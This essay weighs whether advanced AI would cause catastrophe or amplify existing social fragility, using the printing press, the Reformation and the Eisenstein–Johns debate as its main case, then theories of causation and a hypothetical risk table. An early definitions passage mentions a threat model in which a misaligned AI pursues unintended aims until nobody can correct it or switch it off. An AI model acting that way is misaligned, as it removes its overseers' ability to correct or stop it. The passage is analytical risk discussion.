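# Is advanced AI a cause of catastrophe or an amplifier of existing fragility?

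## The question, and what happened in the age of print

When a disaster follows the arrival of a powerful technology, the cause may be the technology, the state society was already in, or both. Historians have argued for centuries over the case of the printing press. Around 1450, Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz. Over the next two hundred years, western Christianity broke apart, wars between Catholics and Protestants killed millions of people, and courts executed tens of thousands for witchcraft. But before the press arrived, the Church already had a reputation for corruption, and the emperor could not make the German princes obey him. Some historians, such as Elizabeth Eisenstein, attribute large effects to the press itself, while others, such as Adrian Johns, emphasize the people and institutions that used it.

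People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same question, except that they have to answer it beforehand. Would advanced AI bring disaster on a well-run society, or would it mostly make old weaknesses worse, so that well-run societies came through? AI could also wear down institutions that were sound when it arrived, and some historians see something similar in the history of print.

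### Some terms

"Advanced AI" is a loose name for general-purpose systems that can do much of the intellectual work of skilled people and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and for the stronger systems developers hope to build next. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, used to decide what to guard against. One AI threat model starts with misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend, and ends with nobody able to correct the system or switch it off. Another starts with a criminal who uses an obedient system to break into the computers that run a power grid. That attack does little damage if the grid's operators have patched their software and can restart the plant by hand. So a threat model includes claims about the surrounding society as well as the machine, even when its author does not state them.

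In this field, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, lasting social collapse or permanent loss of human control. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity could not recover. The Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 was a catastrophe for Germany but not an existential one, because the population recovered over the following century.

Fragility is the degree to which a society's institutions fail under a shock that sound ones would absorb. Its opposite, resilience, is the capacity to absorb a shock, keep working and recover. A failed harvest causes a famine in a state without full granaries and passable roads, but only a hard winter in a state that has them. The concept is easy to use circularly. If the only evidence that Europe was fragile in 1500 is that it fell apart after 1517, calling it fragile explains nothing. The evidence has to come from before the shock, or at least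 from somewhere other than the disaster.

### The spread of the press

Gutenberg had his Bible on sale by 1455 but then went bankrupt, as did his apprentices and the bank that seized his press, according to the historian Ada Palmer in a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*. A printer had to pay for paper and labour up front and then find several hundred buyers, more than any small inland town had. Printing began to succeed commercially in Venice, where a printer could give ten copies to each of thirty ships' captains bound for different ports. Palmer says the trade took about forty years to become profitable, and that cheap pamphlets, which did more than books to spread news and quarrels, became established only in the 1510s.

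Printing presses spread fast despite the bankruptcies. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) reports that by 1500, 60 of the 100 largest European cities had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) counts 205 cities of all sizes that had adopted printing by then.

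Estimates of the fall in book prices differ, and much of the gap may come from the periods they cover. Rubin gives a fall of around 85 percent, which includes savings on paper and ink, while Dittmar gives a fall of two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. In a 2019 post on a London School of Economics blog, Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold found that the raw price of books fell by 2.4 percent a year for more than a century. At that rate, counting from 1450, prices would have fallen about 70 percent by 1500 and 85 percent by around 1530, well into the Reformation.

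### The upheavals

In October 1517 Martin Luther, a friar and professor at Wittenberg in Saxony, issued his Ninety-five Theses against what he saw as errors and abuses in the Church. He first circulated them privately, but printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel soon published editions. Between 1517 and 1520, by Rubin's figures, Luther's thirty publications sold more than 300,000 copies. This began the Reformation, in which the Protestant churches broke with Rome. By 1530 about a third of the German-speaking cities in Rubin's data had adopted it.

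The German Peasants' War followed within a few years. Its grievances were old. The Black Death had made labour scarce in the fourteenth century, and the surviving peasants won better terms from their lords. Lords later took those terms back, closed off woods and fishing waters, and added new dues. In 1525 the rebels set out their demands in the Twelve Articles. *Summer of Fire and Blood*, the London Review of Books' review of Lyndal Roper's history of the war, describes the articles as a synthesis of older complaints and puts the print run at 25,000 copies. Roper writes in *How the German Peasants' War Exposed 16th-Century Europe's Fragile Foundations* that well over a hundred thousand people took part at the height of the rising, and that the lords' authority collapsed for several months. The historian Marshall, in *Down with the Ox Tax!*, finds no real earlier comparison for the war's scale.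 That is a reason to suspect that something besides the old grievances contributed. It is harder to say whether the new element was print, because Luther's preaching was also new.

In France, Calvinist congregations multiplied across the west and south in the 1550s, and civil war between them and the Catholics began in 1562. It ended in 1598 with an edict that gave the Protestants limited rights. In the Low Countries, the Spanish Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555, and the northern provinces later revolted. Leiden lost a third of its people while under siege by Spanish forces in the 1570s. The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 as a rising of Protestant nobles in Bohemia. It drew in Denmark, Sweden, Spain and France, and most of the fighting took place on German soil.

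The witch trials overlapped with these events. Europeans had believed in witches for centuries without hunting them on a large scale. During the fifteenth century, some theologians developed a new doctrine that witches belonged to a conspiracy with the devil, and in 1487 the Dominican inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published a practical handbook for prosecuting them, the *Malleus maleficarum*. Thirteen more editions had appeared by 1520. The doctrine was older than the press, but until then it had circulated mainly among churchmen.

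| Upheaval | Dates | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| German Peasants' War | 1524–26 | as many as 100,000 peasants killed, by Marshall's figure |
| French wars of religion | 1562–98 | roughly 2 to 4 million dead |
| Thirty Years' War | 1618–48 | roughly 4.5 to 8 million dead |
| Witch trials | about 1450–1750 | about 90,000 people prosecuted, about 45,000 executed |

The totals for the two larger wars are rough because hunger and disease killed far more people than battle did, and historians have to estimate those deaths from patchy local records. Luther wrote 67 years after Gutenberg's first printing, and the Thirty Years' War broke out about a century after Luther, so dynastic rivalries and a hundred years of religious politics came between the press and the fighting. Still, Dittmar warns against treating such wars as external shocks, since printed matter was critical to spreading the religious division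 that the two sides fought over. He suggests that the wars may even have offset some of printing's economic benefits.

### What was already wrong

Rubin argues that Luther's complaints found an audience so quickly because hostility to the papacy was already long-standing. Church abuses had become more conspicuous over the preceding century. The Church took money for indulgences, which cancelled part of the punishment due for sins. Clerics bought and sold offices, and priests lived with concubines and enjoyed legal privileges that laymen did not. Jan Hus, a Prague priest, had attacked many of these abuses before Europe had a printing press. A Church council had him burned in 1415, and his followers then held off crusading armies for some fifteen years. Religious revolt and war were therefore possible without print, though the Hussite movement stayed largely in Bohemia and Luther's spread more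 widely.

The Holy Roman Empire, which covered Germany and much of central Europe, was a patchwork of principalities, bishoprics and self-governing cities under an elected emperor with little power to compel them. A prince or city council that wanted the Reformation could usually adopt it, and many did, because it gave them more power against the Church and a claim on its property. Of 65 imperial cities, which answered to no prince, 50 accepted the Reformation at least for a time. Local authorities who opposed it could often stop it. Cologne, for example, stayed Catholic even though it was one of the largest printing centres in the Empire.

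Another factor was the Ottoman Empire, which took Constantinople in 1453 and besieged Vienna in 1529. The Ottoman threat led the pope and the emperor, Charles V, to make concessions to reformers they might otherwise have crushed. Rubin, who makes one of the strongest cases for the influence of print, mentions the Ottomans for this reason and denies that the Reformation was a "mono-causal event".

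Some of these strains were partly tied to printing itself. The Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers, and its orders included indulgences. Indulgences were one of the oldest grievances against Rome, and by 1517 they were being printed on the same presses that would soon print Luther's attack on them.

### How people compare AI with print

Technologists like to compare AI with Gutenberg's press. Ada Palmer, a science fiction writer who also teaches early modern history at the University of Chicago, says in an interview that people in Silicon Valley ask her whether they have lived through six such revolutions, ten years apart (Liu, Palmer and Erkers 2026, *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row*). She answers that there has been one, the computer. She sees the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI as successive uses of that invention,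 much as pamphlets and newspapers were successive uses of the press. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that print kept producing new upheavals in this way for 150 years, and that pamphlets made the Reformation possible as mobile phones made the Arab Spring possible.

Her view affects how blame is assigned. Suppose that social media has already damaged public trust, and that AI now does more harm because trust is low. Someone who dates the technology from the first chatbots will count the low trust as an existing weakness of society, while someone who dates it from the computer will count it as one of the technology's earlier effects. Print raises the same difficulty, because a historian who starts with the pamphlets of the 1510s will find more existing problems than one who starts in 1450.

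Ken Liu, the other writer in the interview, distrusts historical comparisons. He says people in power invoke history to make their actions look inevitable, and so to excuse them. Palmer agrees that explaining history entirely by great forces leaves no room for choice.

The art historian Drimmer (2025), in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, disputes the history behind the slogan in her title, which she hears from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others who want the public to expect similar benefits from AI. She points out that printing is far older than Gutenberg. Mesopotamians were pressing images into clay with carved cylinders thousands of years ago, and Asian printers were using woodblocks in the eighth century. If the slogan refers to the movable-type press, that press depended on paper mills, roads, waterways and people who could already read. Print made one kind of merchandise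 cheaper, but Drimmer denies that this amounts to democracy, or that words on paper are the same thing as knowledge.

Palmer's earlier writing is open to some of this criticism. *We are an information revolution species* (Palmer, 2023), an essay for a collection that Microsoft published, credits new information technologies with enabling the Reformation and the Enlightenment, and describes AI as a further "democratization of information". The objection applies equally to gloomy slogans, such as that the press caused the wars of religion. It is less damaging to the claim that print mattered at all. Europe already had roads, rivers and readers in 1400, so these alone cannot explain what changed after 1450, though they may explain much of where and how fast it changed.

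### Two remedies

The answer seems to matter because it affects which measures make sense. If advanced AI would bring catastrophe even to well-run societies, the natural response is to restrain it with technology-side measures, which change the AI itself or who may build and use it. These include alignment work, which tries to make systems pursue the aims their developers intend, as well as release standards and legal limits. If AI is dangerous mainly where institutions are already failing, the case is stronger for society-side measures, which make institutions and infrastructure better able to withstand its effects.

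In a 2023 essay, Palmer illustrated the second answer, that AI amplifies existing fragility, with a leaking cup. If a precious elixir leaks out, "we need to fix the cup, not fear the elixir". She was writing about the livelihoods of artists, actors and musicians, whom a broken copyright system was already failing before ChatGPT appeared, and the image fits that problem well. Extending it to catastrophe requires assuming that the elixir does not damage the cup. If AI damages the institutions that are supposed to contain it, a government could keep repairing them indefinitely while the source of the damage grew.

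Identifying the cause of a catastrophe may also not be enough to choose a remedy. A town of wooden houses can reduce fires by restricting open flames or by rebuilding in brick. Whether the townspeople blame the flames or the wood does not affect which option is cheaper, faster or more likely to work.

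## Did the printing press have effects of its own?

A printing press has no effect unless people set the type, buy the paper and find readers, so every effect of printing is also an effect of what people did with it. Historians disagree about whether the press still influenced its users in the same way wherever they set it up. Eisenstein, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), argued that in several respects it did. Johns, in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), replied that most of the qualities she credited to the press came from the people and institutions around it. If he is right, the same machine could have had quite different results in a Europe with different guilds, courts and churches.

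### Eisenstein's argument

Eisenstein was a historian of the French Revolution who came to the subject in the 1960s, partly through Marshall McLuhan's *The Gutenberg Galaxy*, which made large claims about print and the mind but paid little attention to historical context. She looked for a book or long article surveying what printing had changed and found none. She starts with the print shops that appeared in towns across Europe within about two decades, rather than with one device in Mainz. She writes mainly about scholars who already read Latin, and much less about people learning to read.

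The argument begins with how many more books printing produced. Eisenstein (1968), in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*, an early version of part of the book, estimated that a hard-working copyist produced about two books a year. An early printed edition ran to between 200 and 1,000 copies. The clerk in Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales* longs for twenty books. By her rough count, it took ten copyists to supply one such reader, while one printer was supplying twenty such readers before 1500. She then asked how this increase changed reading and scholarship. Later historians have argued most about three of her answers: dissemination, standardization and fixity.

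Eisenstein thought the most important change for scholars was that one reader could now own many different books. In her view, describing dissemination as the spread of more copies to more readers left this out. A medieval scholar often had to travel to consult books, and might spend years writing commentary on a single text. A scholar who owned many books could compare authorities and notice where they contradicted each other. For example, printers issued both ancient and medieval maps, and the disagreements between them gave geographers a reason to sort them out.

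This was her answer to *L'Apparition du livre* (1958), by the French historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin. They observed that early printers mostly reissued old texts, and concluded that printing did not speed up the adoption of new theories. Copernicus's book of 1543, which put the sun at the centre of the planets' motions, had no second edition until 1566. Eisenstein replied that readers with more old texts to compare were more likely to come up with new theories. She added that the astronomer Erasmus Reinhold had published tables based on Copernicus in 1551, and that they were widely used. Counting editions of the original book therefore misses some of its influence.

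Standardization means that readers in distant places have the same page, map or table in front of them. Eisenstein admitted that early editions were full of errors and variants. But an author who found a mistake could now publish one correction for hundreds of copies, which was impossible when each manuscript had its own mistakes. Printing could also repeat the same error across a whole edition, as in 1631, when the king's printer in London published a Bible that left "not" out of the commandment against adultery. Eisenstein also thought that page numbers, indexes and title pages taught readers to organize information more systematically. But some of these habits were older than print. Paul Duguid, whom *Introduction Reading Matter* cites, argued that merchants had refined indexing, alphabetical order and page numbering in their account books first.

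Printing gave texts fixity, meaning that they stayed the same from copy to copy and so from one generation to the next. Eisenstein called this power to preserve texts possibly the most important of all print's powers. Before print, every copyist introduced new errors, and manuscripts were lost to damp, vermin, fire and theft. In 1417 the Italian book-hunter Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of a poem by the Roman writer Lucretius, which described a world of atoms. That manuscript later disappeared, and the poem's survival remained uncertain until a printer published it in 1473. Thirty more editions followed by 1600. Astronomers also benefited, because they could improve on their predecessors' tables instead of struggling to recover them.

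Eisenstein's account of religion uses all of these effects, which could have opposite results for different readers. With more copies available, some people read widely, while others filled their shelves with catechisms and Bibles and read nothing else. She therefore expected print to make some people more worldly and others more devout. Print also spread nonsense, such as a collection of mystical writings attributed to Hermes Trismegistus, a legendary Egyptian sage. Scholars printed fifteen editions of it before 1500 and only later discovered that it had been compiled in the third century AD.

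Eisenstein suggested that fixity made religious divisions harder to undo. Earlier generations had erased and redrawn the line between orthodoxy and heresy, but a printed condemnation or excommunication left a more lasting mark. Kings also gave local printers the right to supply prayer books to their clergy, which took some of the Church's texts out of the pope's control. She offered these ideas as conjectures, supported by examples rather than measurements, but they suggest how print could have prolonged quarrels that it did not start.

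In her preface, Eisenstein stresses that she wrote "an agent" in her title rather than "the agent", and that other forces were changing Western Europe too. She calls it absurd to reduce the other developments of the period to a shift in communications. She wanted to explain why "many variables, long present, began to interact in new ways". Factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of another. Printing presses and resentment of the clergy, for example, might each do little without the other.

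She also warns that a preface's disclaimers are convincing only if the rest of the book supports them. Many readers have taken a simpler message from her work. *Sociocultural Systems*, a sociology text, presents the press as "the primary agent of change" in her account, and The Victorian Web summarizes her as finding that the printed book led to centuries of religious wars. But she concentrated on cultural and intellectual movements and left political questions for another book, so a causal account of the wars would have to go well beyond hers.

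### Johns's reply

Johns disputed the idea that print made texts reliable. Early printers thought of themselves as craftsmen, and customers expected them to interpret an author's copy rather than reproduce it letter by letter, so an author who cared about the exact words had to supervise the work in person. Unauthorized printing was also rampant. By about 1525, other printers were producing Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of his own printers. Johns says these practices made any book "difficult to trust".

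Worden explains in *Pens and Heads*, a review of Johns's book, that a reader could not tell whether the author named on the title page would have accepted responsibility for the contents. On this view, new ideas succeeded at least partly because they had patrons, printing houses or censors on their side. Worden also thinks Eisenstein argued for the certainty of print less insistently than Johns's criticisms suggest.

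Johns denied that the press was what made some printed texts stable. Williams (2004), in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*, quotes his view that preservative power belongs to "printing put to use in particular ways". Johns's best example is the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, whom Eisenstein had also used as an example. According to The Austin Chronicle's review of *The Nature of the Book*, Tycho worked from a castle with its own press, controlled every step of publication, and delivered his observations by hand to noblemen and universities. His books were reliable because he had the money and position to keep other people from interfering with them.

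Authors without a castle needed institutions to help readers trust their work. According to Whiki's *Johns 1998*, a scholar's reading notes on the book, the Royal Society of London built trust in scientific reports during the later seventeenth century by keeping a register of discoveries and their discoverers, an idea it took from the guild that governed London's book trade. It also had selected fellows read new books and report back to the others. Johns says lawmakers later developed copyright largely to separate authorized books from pirated ones.

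Johns also tells the story of the missing "not", but while Eisenstein uses it to illustrate the uniformity of print, Johns follows what happened to the printer. The printer had to pay a serious fine, and the archbishop of Canterbury then made him publish three ancient Greek texts as a further penalty. Both historians can be right, because the press multiplied the mistake and it took a government to punish it.

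In a review quoted in Whiki's *Grafton 1980*, the historian Anthony Grafton complained that Eisenstein understated how stable a text could be before print. If manuscripts were more stable than she thought and printed books were less stable, the change in accuracy around 1450 was smaller than she claimed.

These criticisms weaken her claims about dissemination much less. Clark notes in *The End of Print* that the first printed books looked the same as manuscripts, and that only the pace and scale of output were new. A religious movement needs pace and scale most. Printing ninety unauthorized Bibles for every authorized one is bad for preserving Luther's exact words but excellent for spreading his message. Much of Johns's evidence also comes from science in seventeenth-century England, where a small error in a table or diagram could ruin a book, whereas a pamphlet against the pope could still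 be effective with many misprints.

### The exchange of 2002, and a different defence

The *American Historical Review* published an exchange between Eisenstein and Johns in February 2002. In *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*, Eisenstein (2002) wrote that they agreed more than some reviewers had said, and called his book impressive in many respects. By Williams's account, her main complaint was that Johns moved between fifteenth-century print shops and nineteenth-century industrial presses as if the four hundred years between them hardly mattered, which she thought made the original revolution disappear.

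In *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*, Johns (2002) replied to Eisenstein that the beginning of print culture was one of the most important episodes in Western history. He meant his book to supplement hers rather than replace it, but he also thought her approach had faults that could not easily be fixed from within. Williams quotes him as calling his book "something of a draft manifesto" for a different way to understand why print mattered.

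Neither Eisenstein nor Johns moved very far. Eisenstein reaffirmed her thesis in an essay for the 2005 edition of *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, the abridged version of her book. Johns (2006) praised a history of print by the Cambridge librarian David McKitterick, which found that printing had introduced variation as well as uniformity. In McKitterick's account, the effects that people associate with Gutenberg took hold gradually over about four centuries, for cultural reasons at least as much as technical ones. Still, Johns conceded that the revisionists had no general history to rival Eisenstein's.

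If readers could not rely on printed texts until the eighteenth or nineteenth century, then reliable texts cannot explain the upheaval in Germany in the 1520s. But the great increase in output had already happened by 1500. So the case for print as a cause of the Reformation depends mostly on volume, speed and price, and Johns's criticisms do little to weaken it.

The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass defended Eisenstein on other grounds. He accepts that her thesis has problems but thinks its main claim, that printing had revolutionary effects, is even stronger than she proposed. In his view, critics who point to the survival of manuscripts confuse printing with the printing of books. Books were a fairly small part of what early presses produced. Much of the rest was small jobs such as indulgences, almanacs and blank forms.

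A printed form leaves gaps to fill in by hand, so printing created more handwriting rather than ending it. Arguments about corrupt texts and false title pages also hardly apply to a one-page form. Eisenstein began to make this point in 1968, when she wrote that Gutenberg's indulgences and calendars deserved at least as much attention as his Bibles. She thought such small printing jobs suited advertising, official propaganda, sedition and red tape better than anything scribes had produced.

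This revision makes print's effects look more practical and less intellectual, and it returns attention to institutions. A thousand blank indulgences are useful only to an organization with agents to sell them and buyers who believe in them. The Church already had both in 1450. Printing let it do more of what it was doing, including things people already resented.

### Doubts about the Reformation

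Historians can accept that print had large effects and still doubt that it caused the Reformation. Febvre and Martin declined to revive what they called the "ridiculous thesis" that the Reformation was a product of the press. Williams reports that they saw printing as one of several factors in the period's changes, and gave more weight to the move from Latin to the languages people spoke. They doubted that a book could often change anyone's mind by itself, but thought it could supply arguments to people who already leaned toward its view.

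Most Germans in the 1520s could not read. Robert Scribner, a historian of popular religion in Germany, argued that they learned about the new ideas mainly by ear, from sermons, songs, conversation and people reading aloud, and that historians who study pamphlets had therefore overrated print. This is a strong argument against the idea that private reading converted peasants. But print could still have mattered, because a preacher with a pamphlet could pass its contents on to several hundred people in a morning. To separate the influence of print from that of preaching, historians would need to know where preachers got their ideas, and whether the new preaching took hold sooner in towns with a press. A later section examines Rubin's statistical work on the second question.

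In Germany, supporters of reform dominated the presses during Luther's first years as a public figure, and printing grew quickly. Pettegree and Hall (2004), in *The Reformation and the Book*, asked whether the same pattern held elsewhere, using a trial survey of publishing across Europe and a detailed study of France. They found that the book trade's structure differed radically from region to region, in ways that could help or hinder controversial writing. France departed from the German pattern in almost every respect. They therefore questioned whether print and Protestantism had any natural affinity.

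This conclusion is compatible with a more modest version of Eisenstein's. First Things' *The Typographical Reformation* agrees with her that no religious movement before Protestantism had made full use of the press. But being first to exploit the press does not mean that it favoured Protestants, and Catholics could print too. France also had 36 years of civil war without a German-style flood of reforming pamphlets, which suggests that such a flood was not necessary for a religious war.

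### Comparisons with Bohemia, East Asia and the seventeenth century

One way to test these arguments is to look for upheavals without print, and for print without upheavals.

The Hussite revolt in Bohemia is the best example of the former. It had most of the features of the later Reformation, including attacks on the clergy's wealth, preaching in the local language, an armed population and a church that broke with Roman practice. Manuscripts had carried the ideas of John Wyclif, an English critic of the Church, from Oxford to Prague, where Jan Hus took them up. The Hussites also lasted, and in 1436 representatives of a Church council accepted one of their chief demands, that Bohemian laypeople could receive the wine as well as the bread at communion.

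So the Hussites won lasting concessions from the Church without a printing press, but it is unclear why their movement stopped near Bohemia's borders. One explanation is the absence of print. Another is that the movement preached largely in Czech and drew on Czech hostility to Germans, so it had little to offer neighbouring peoples. Luther wrote in German and had a much larger audience nearby. Historians have only one Hussite revolt to study, so they cannot separate these explanations.

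In East Asia, by contrast, printing began centuries earlier than in Europe and led to nothing like the Reformation. The oldest dated printed book that survives complete is a Chinese Buddhist text of 868. By the eleventh century China had movable type as well as woodblocks, and printers were producing Buddhist texts on an industrial scale and complaining about pirated copies. Korean printers were using metal type by 1377. East Asia's history therefore suggests that printing does not tend to break up religions wherever people adopt it.

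But printing technology and society in China and Korea were not quite the same as in Europe. Chinese printers mostly carved whole pages in wood, because a script with thousands of characters makes movable type expensive. They could print a few dozen copies and store the blocks, so they had less need to sell hundreds of copies at once. The Korean court kept much of the metal type in its own hands. China also had no single church that claimed authority over every believer, so it had none that could split as Europe's did. Eisenstein set Asia aside for reasons of scope, and used the phrase "print culture" only for Europe after Gutenberg. The comparison makes it hard to believe that print has the same effect in every society, but Europe was different in too many ways to tell which differences mattered.

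The third comparison is with states that had few presses but still fell into disorder in the seventeenth century. In the Ottoman Empire, rebels fought the government across Anatolia from the 1590s, and soldiers killed sultans in 1622 and 1648. The empire's Jewish and Christian communities had some presses, but nobody there printed books in Turkish with Arabic type until the 1720s. Russia, where printing was scarce, went through famine, civil war and invasion between 1598 and 1613. Bad harvests in a cold period, heavy taxes and unpaid soldiers caused unrest in both states and in Germany.

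These cases suggest that some of the bloodshed of the Thirty Years' War might have happened without print. But the Ottoman rebels fought mostly over pay, taxes and office, and the Russian factions over who should be tsar, so we can't infer from these conflicts whether Germans would have divided into Lutherans, Calvinists and Catholics without print.

Russia also offers some evidence for Eisenstein. In the 1650s Patriarch Nikon, the head of the Russian Church, had the Moscow press print corrected service books and required priests to use them. Many believers refused to give up the old texts and rituals, and their descendants, the Old Believers, remain a separate group today. Manuscripts had differed before, but a small, state-controlled press was enough to make every parish choose between versions. But Nikon's decision to impose the changes by force mattered at least as much, and people had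 also quarreled over wording when books were copied by hand.

### When technology drives society

Much of this dispute is about technological determinism, the view that technology develops somewhat independently of people's wishes and shapes society. Historians mostly use the phrase to criticize one another. In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that the phrase describes a useful family of claims, some of which are true under certain conditions.

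One of his conditions is the scale of the analysis. Someone who studies a single London printing house, as Johns often does, sees printers, authors and officials making choices that could have gone differently. Someone who studies a continent over two centuries, as Eisenstein does, sees hundreds of towns ending up with much the same kind of business. Both observations can be correct, but anyone who takes the wider view has to explain why so many separate choices led to similar results.

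Dafoe's explanation, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, is competition. People try out different technologies and different ways of organizing themselves to use them. Some combinations bring more wealth or military power than others, and rivals who don't copy them lose trade, territory or independence. Over time the successful combinations spread, even if most people would have preferred to live without them. Where competition is weak, local customs and institutions have more influence over what a technology does. Dafoe can therefore accept many findings of historians who stress human choice, while denying that those findings hold at every scale.

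Dafoe's theory is easy to overuse, because any technology that spread can look inevitable afterwards. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that even military historians, who pay close attention to leadership and tactics, can fall into deterministic explanations without saying so. Applying the theory well requires evidence that those who refused the technology lost something by refusing it.

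The evidence on the press is mixed. A German town that banned printing would have lost its printers and their customers to the next town. Dittmar found that European cities with a press before 1500 later grew much faster than similar cities without one. Religious parties were under similar pressure, since a side that refused to print left the pamphlet trade to its opponents. Large states had more time. The Ottomans had no Turkish press for more than 250 years after Gutenberg, yet were still strong enough to besiege Vienna a second time in 1683. Competition can therefore explain why presses spread so quickly among Europe's crowded towns and principalities, but city councils and princes still had considerable choice in how to respond to Luther.

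## Cause, trigger, amplifier and erosion: how to tell them apart

Eisenstein called the printing press an agent of change, and Febvre and Martin counted it as one factor among several. Both descriptions could be true, because neither specifies what would have happened in the same Europe without a press, or in a better-governed Europe with one. Claims about AI are often vague in the same way. Someone who says AI caused a disaster may mean that it would have ruined any society, that it destroyed one that was already weak, or only that it determined when the disaster happened.

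### Five causal roles

- An originating cause makes catastrophe much more likely even where institutions are sound. In the same way, carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler can kill healthy people in their sleep as well as frail ones.
- An amplifier makes catastrophe much more likely where institutions are fragile, and hardly more likely where they are sound. Most people who slip on an icy pavement get a bruise, but someone with brittle bones may break a hip.
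- Institutional erosion is the process by which a technology makes sound institutions fragile. A leaking gutter can rot the beams of a solid roof over ten winters, until an ordinary snowfall brings it down.
- A trigger is an event that settles when a disaster happens but not whether it happens. A dead tree that falls in Tuesday's wind would have fallen in some other wind before long.
- An enabling condition is something that a disaster needs but that is normally there anyway, so people rarely mention it. Every house fire needs oxygen.

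A single technology can play more than one of these roles. For example, it might amplify existing weaknesses in its first years and erode sound institutions later.

Whether something counts as a trigger depends on the period in question. Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mohamed Atta's cell helps to explain why the attacks came in 2001 rather than 2002, but not why they came in 2001 rather than after 2020, because Osama bin Laden's network would presumably have had another cell ready by then. The cell was therefore a trigger over twenty years, though it may have made the difference between an attack and no attack within a single year. Triggers can still matter, because a society that gets thirty more years before a crisis may use that time to repair its institutions.

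### A needed part of a sufficient set

Few disasters have a cause that was sufficient by itself. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) starts with a house fire that investigators blame on an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was also not sufficient, because the house would not have caught fire without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place.

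Mackie thinks the investigators mean something more complicated. The short-circuit, the inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler belonged to a set of conditions that were together enough to start the fire. Without the short-circuit, the rest of the set would not have been enough. Other sets could have started a fire too, but none of them was complete that day. Mackie calls such a factor an inus condition, from the initials of "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

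Let A be the short-circuit, X the other conditions in its set, and Y every other set of conditions sufficient for a fire. A fire breaks out if and only if (A and X) or Y. A is an inus condition if neither A nor X is sufficient alone. Saying that A caused a particular fire usually also means that A and X were both present and that no set in Y that excludes A was complete.

Historians often find the last part the hardest to establish. The Hussites showed that a religious revolt could happen without the printing press, so a historian who says that print caused Luther's revolt has to argue that no set of conditions that could have produced it without print was complete in Saxony in 1517.

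Epidemiologists use a similar model, which Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. A disease can have several sufficient causes, each made up of component causes, which they draw as slices of a pie. *Educational note*, an article on types of causes, gives the example of a heart attack. In a younger woman the slices may include smoking and oral contraceptives, while an older man may have a heart attack without either. Rothman's definition of a cause covers anything that "initiates or permits" the disease, so applied to a fire it would include both a spark and a missing sprinkler.

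Mackie also noticed that a causal question can be incomplete until we specify the population being compared, which he calls the causal field. Someone who asks "What causes influenza?" may want to know why some people catch it and others don't. The virus is a good answer if the field is human beings in general, but if everyone in the field has been exposed to the virus, the answer has to be something else, such as weaker immunity. Similarly, if two countries both had advanced AI and only one suffered a disaster, the mere presence of AI can't explain the difference, however dangerous AI is.

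### Why people call one condition "the cause"

Mackie's definition treats the short-circuit and the inflammable material alike, but investigators blame only the short-circuit. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to explain such preferences in *Causation in the Law* (1959). According to Dray's *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* (1986), they found two principles at work in everyday speech, law and history. People tend to pick out as causes whatever was abnormal, and also voluntary human acts. They treat the rest as "mere conditions".

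If a hurricane flattens houses in a region that has never had one before, people will blame the hurricane. If hurricanes are common there, they will blame the residents for failing to strengthen their houses, although the wind and the damage are the same. If a man knows a hurricane is coming and deliberately weakens the bracing of his neighbour's roof, they will blame him. These judgments follow two principles: people tend to treat abnormal conditions as causes, and they tend to treat deliberate acts as causes. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds good support for both in experimental psychology.

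According to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law*, Hart and Honoré thought that the line between causes and mere conditions was often a matter of fact rather than legal policy. Dray points out that people first have to choose a standard of what is normal, and that this choice can be a value judgment. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a poor country has a drought and then a famine. A peasant and officials of an international food agency can agree on all the facts about the rain and the granaries but still disagree about the cause. The peasant blames the drought, because harvests are adequate in most years and he expects little from his government. The officials blame the government for not storing grain, because they know that droughts recur and they hold it to the standard of other governments.

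Dray finds the same pattern among historians. A. J. P. Taylor argued that Hitler's foreign policy was aggressive but normal for a country that was potentially the greatest power in Europe. He therefore blamed the Second World War on the other powers, which had neither kept Germany weak nor helped it regain its natural influence. Hugh Trevor-Roper judged Hitler's policies against a shorter period with more demanding standards, by which they were plainly abnormal.

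Arguments about AI can go the same way. Criminals might use an AI system to shut down a hospital whose software is years out of date. Someone who expects hospital computers to be neglected will say that AI caused the shutdown. Someone who expects criminals to have the latest tools will blame the hospital. A third person will blame the criminals because they acted deliberately. All three may agree about what happened, and even about what would have prevented it.

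Legal responsibility is a separate question from causation. Hart and Honoré mention a rule in New York under which a person who negligently starts a fire is liable for the first neighbouring house that burns, but not for any others. The rule limits what the person has to pay for, but the fire still caused the other damage. Similarly, a law that exempted AI developers from liability would not change what their systems had caused.

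### Two imaginary worlds

To choose between preventive measures, a government needs to know how much each would reduce the risk, whatever it calls the cause. The percentages below are hypothetical and give the chance that a society suffers a catastrophe over a fixed period, such as fifty years.

| Institutions | Technology | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Absent | 1% | 1% |
| Sound | Present | 3% | 25% |
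| Fragile | Absent | 5% | 5% |
| Fragile | Present | 30% | 30% |

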